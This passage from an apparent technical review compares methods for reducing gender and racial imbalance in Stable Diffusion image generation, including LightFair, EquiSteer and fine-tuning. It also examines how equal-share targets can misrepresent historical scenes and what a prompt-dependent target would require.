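*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does only that. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, which places words and pictures in a shared space. In that space, "CEO" lies closer to pictures of male CEOs than to pictures of female ones. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between the two distances went with a stronger gender imbalance in the generated pictures. Han and colleagues train the encoder to make the distances equal. To preserve picture quality, they use the original encoder for the first quarter of the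 generation steps and the new one after that. When they switched much later, the imbalance was about as large as in the original model.

LightFair reduced the imbalance score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.73 to 0.30 for gender and from 0.54 to 0.18 for race. On version 2.1, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.33 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.40 for race. Training did not increase the number of faces with ambiguous gender, which equal distances could in theory produce. Of 100 doctors, 5 were close to the classifier's dividing line, compared with 6 before training. The benefit was much smaller on a model that uses a transformer, a newer type of denoising network, where imbalance of an unspecified kind fell only from 0.33 to 0.29.

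For unequal targets, Han and colleagues give the distances different weights. They tried male-to-female ratios of 7:3 and 3:7 for "doctor", starting from a model that drew nine men for every woman, and report that the method adapted to both. These ratios are less extreme than many historical base rates. The weights aren't percentages, so a developer would have to find the right ones by trial and error for each new target.

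### Comparing the methods

Kim and colleagues compare several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same six professions. Lower scores mean more equal shares.

| Method | Gender imbalance | Racial imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Balancing Act | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| LightFair | 0.30 | 0.18 |
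| Text Embedding Steering | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The ranking is less reliable than it appears in the table. Except in the last row, the scores are identical to those Han and colleagues published, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for the ranking. Text Embedding Steering also assigns groups by quota, which removes the random variation that affects methods like Fair Diffusion.

EquiSteer tested the methods on a different set of eight professions, and part of the order reversed. Fair Diffusion reduced the average gender gap from 0.403 to 0.167, while the fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues reduced it only to 0.264. Fair Diffusion did well for doctors and CEOs, but it raised women's share of pilots to 74 percent and left nurses 84 percent female. A developer would have to test the methods on a given set of prompts to find out which works best on those prompts.

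### What happens to historical prompts

All these methods can produce the wrong people for a historical prompt if their target is equal shares. They differ in how easily a developer can change the target for one request.

Steering methods need only a simple change to use the target distribution q. EquiSteer would draw the group from q instead of giving each group equal probability, and Text Embedding Steering would set its quotas to match q. For the signers of the Declaration of Independence, q would be 100 percent White men, and steering toward it would correct some of the errors an unadjusted model makes.

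Even with equal shares as the target, EquiSteer's gate might prevent some errors, but its designers calibrated it on prompts that state the attribute, such as "a male cleaner". It separates those from neutral prompts almost perfectly, including for attributes such as religion and disability, but those results don't show how it handles a constraint that the prompt only implies. The gate measures how strongly the model associates a prompt with a group, and a strong association can come from a rule or a stereotype. A threshold low enough to exempt "a pope" from adjustment might therefore also exempt "a nurse", for which unadjusted Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men less than 1 percent of the time.

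Long prompts trigger the gate more often, so the software leaves more of those pictures unadjusted. A historical prompt that describes the period, place and clothing could therefore avoid an unwanted edit that a shorter version would receive.

A target trained into the weights affects every prompt that resembles the training prompts. Developers want some of this generalization because they can't train on every wording. Shen and colleagues trained only on prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", then tested the model on 40 captions worded differently. The gender difference fell from 60 to 32 percentage points, and racial imbalance fell less. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the gender difference fell from 80 to 23 points, although none of the training prompts asked for a painting. The effect also extended to images of two or three people.

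The same spread could make images inaccurate when a user requests an oil painting of an 18th-century English judge. One of the 40 captions, "Vintage photo of rancher", suggests the past, but the reported scores average its results with those of the other 39. The scores also measure distance from equal shares rather than from the demographics of ranchers in any period.

Both fine-tuning studies also tested for side effects on prompts unrelated to occupations. Shen and colleagues generated six pictures for each of 19 prompts written by real users. Most still closely resembled the original model's pictures, but a prompt for a painting of a woman produced more Asian women, though not more Black or Indian women, and the model seemed worse at depicting the rapper Snoop Dogg. The researchers note that this was one author's judgment of a small sample. Han and colleagues ran a similar check with 16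 prompts on subjects such as Taylor Swift, dogs and ruins, and found the pictures almost unchanged.

Neither check compares the people in a historical scene with a record of who was there. No test was found of whether training for equal shares carries over to historical prompts, so it is unknown how often a model trained this way would draw a female or Black signer of the Declaration of Independence.

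Fine-tuning can be applied to some requests and not others. In both papers, the main versions store the changes in an adapter, a small set of weights that the software adds to the original model. A developer could load the adapter for "a doctor" and leave it out for "a signer of the Declaration of Independence". The developer could also include historical prompts in training, each with its own target, because the alignment loss doesn't require all prompts to share one. This would help with the prompts the developer thought of, but the model would have to generalize to others, and a model that learned "19th-century US presidents are men" might wrongly apply that pattern to 19th-century nurses.

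### What a prompt-dependent target needs

All these methods need someone to supply q. To change q automatically with the prompt, a system must be able to detect constraints and estimate q, and it needs a rule for uncertain cases.

Detection has to cover each attribute separately and include constraints that the prompt only implies, such as the gender of "a pope". A language model can do this before generation starts, as in the context-aware methods tested on DivBench. In pictures of several people, detection has to work person by person. EquiSteer makes one decision for the whole picture, so the word "male" in "a male officer and a cook" can switch off the adjustment for the cook too. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest using the cross-attention layers to find each person's part of the picture, but leave this to future work.

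For past settings, the estimate of q can come from records or the other sources discussed earlier, but it has to use groups that the method can tell apart. EquiSteer's five racial groups don't include Middle Eastern people, so it can't directly target a plausible mix of Ottoman judges. Shen and colleagues merged White, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one class because their classifier struggled to separate them. Their method could be trained towards a target for Black cowboys but not towards separate targets for White and Mexican ones. Developers may need new steering vectors or a new classifier before they can use a good historical estimate.

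Uncertainty about the size of a share is fairly easy to handle. If estimates of the share of Black cowboys run from 4 to 25 percent and the developer has no reason to favor any part of the range, the software can use the midpoint, 14.5 percent. About 47 percent of sets of four single-person pictures would then include a Black cowboy. Drawing a new share at random from the range for each set makes little difference, lowering the figure to 45 percent.

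Uncertainty about whether a group was present at all is harder to handle, because an average can be wrong whether or not the group was there. Suppose the system is 90 percent sure that a role excluded women, and estimates that women would otherwise have been 30 percent of the people in it. The average target is 3 percent. If the role did exclude women, 3 percent of the pictures wrongly include them, and if it didn't, women appear at a tenth of their real share. A developer could instead use zero until someone finds evidence of women in the role, use 30 percent until someone finds evidence of a ban, or ask the user. For a museum display, it may be best to send the prompt to a historian, but a service that answers in seconds needs a default. The choice of default depends on whether the developer considers a false inclusion or a false omission worse.
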